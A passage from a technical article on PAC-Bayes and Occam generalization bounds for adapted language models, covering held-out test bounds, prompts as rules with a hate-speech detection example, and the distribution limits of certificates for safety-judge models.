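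A sharper formula would help only where errors are rare. For small c, the binary KL penalty is 4% smaller than the square-root penalty at an error rate of 36%, and 40% smaller at an error rate of 10%.

The result is less impressive than it looks because the datasets are large. Each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 prompts, less than 6% of the smallest dataset. Most of the prompts counted in the bound were therefore not used to train the final model. A held-out test on 4,096 of these unused prompts would have given a guarantee only 2.4 points below the measured accuracy, according to the formula that Zhu and colleagues give for a model chosen independently of the test data. It would also have covered the teacher, which is more accurate.

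They use that formula to test each student in the three domains it was not trained on. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's accuracy. The mathematics student improved most, with guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's. These results do not depend on code length, because each student was fixed before the test.

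### Prompts as rules

A developer can also adapt a language model by changing only its instructions. The prompt is then the rule, and the prior is the probability a language model assigns to each text. A prompt with probability P adds ln(1/P) nats to the bound's complexity term, so natural wording adds less than odd wording. Victor Akinwande and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and obtained tight bounds for image classification with large samples.

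Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied it to much smaller samples. They used 150 to 300 examples to find prompts with which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could recognise hate speech in online comments. To reduce the bound's penalty on good prompts, they had the model read a short description of the task before it assigned probabilities. They then searched automatically for the prompt with the smallest bound at δ = 0.1.

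| Prompt | Text before the prompt | Cost (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | Task description | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | None | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
| A 30-word question, chosen for accuracy alone | Task description | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.63 |

The long question had the fewest training errors, but its bound is above 1 and its test error is higher than the short question's. Overfitting would explain this, though the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap. The search also tested some prompts on more examples than others, which accounts for part of the difference between the bounds.

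The paper states the Tolstikhin–Seldin bound, which would give 0.61 for the best prompt, but the published value of 0.468 matches the mixed-rate bound with 160 examples. The binary KL bound would lower it to 0.370. All these bounds require a sample size fixed in advance, but the search gave more examples to prompts that were doing well. A strict certificate would therefore need a bound that holds for all sample sizes at once.

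Madras and colleagues also tried a hand-written prompt, "Does this input contain hate speech?", which does even better on this data. Judging by the published figures, it made 7 mistakes on 40 examples in one run. If they wrote the prompt without looking at those examples, it needs no prior, and the Chernoff test-set bound is 0.33.

### One data distribution and one rule

These certificates apply only to new data from the same distribution as the sample. For a safety judge, this distribution depends on the users' prompts, the model that writes the responses, its system prompt and its sampling settings. The BeaverTails responses all come from one model, Alpaca-7B, so a certificate of 0.169 on that dataset does not bound the judge's loss when it monitors a different model. The Egida certificates bound the loss on the mixture of responses from ten models, but not the loss on any one model's responses.

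If a developer changes the monitored model, they can label a new sample and evaluate the same judge on it. The judge is already fixed, so an ordinary test-set bound applies and the judge's code length no longer matters. Zhu and colleagues also exclude live online tools and other environments that change between training and use. The examples must also be independent, so several responses to the same prompt provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts.

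The language-model certificates also use a posterior with all its weight on one rule, so they apply to the deployed model itself. But the divergence then counts every bit of that rule's code, including bits that hardly affect its predictions. Suppose the last 8 bits of the 80-bit adaptor's scale made no difference to its errors. A posterior spread evenly over all 256 settings of those bits would have the same training loss and 5.5 nats less divergence, lowering the first binary KL bound in the example from 0.194 to about 0.186.

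The Occam version of the binary KL bound, which has no logarithmic term, gives 0.189 for the same adaptor. Choosing many rules over one therefore makes little difference for a code this short. Large networks leave more room for improvement, because many of their weights can be stored less precisely without causing more errors.
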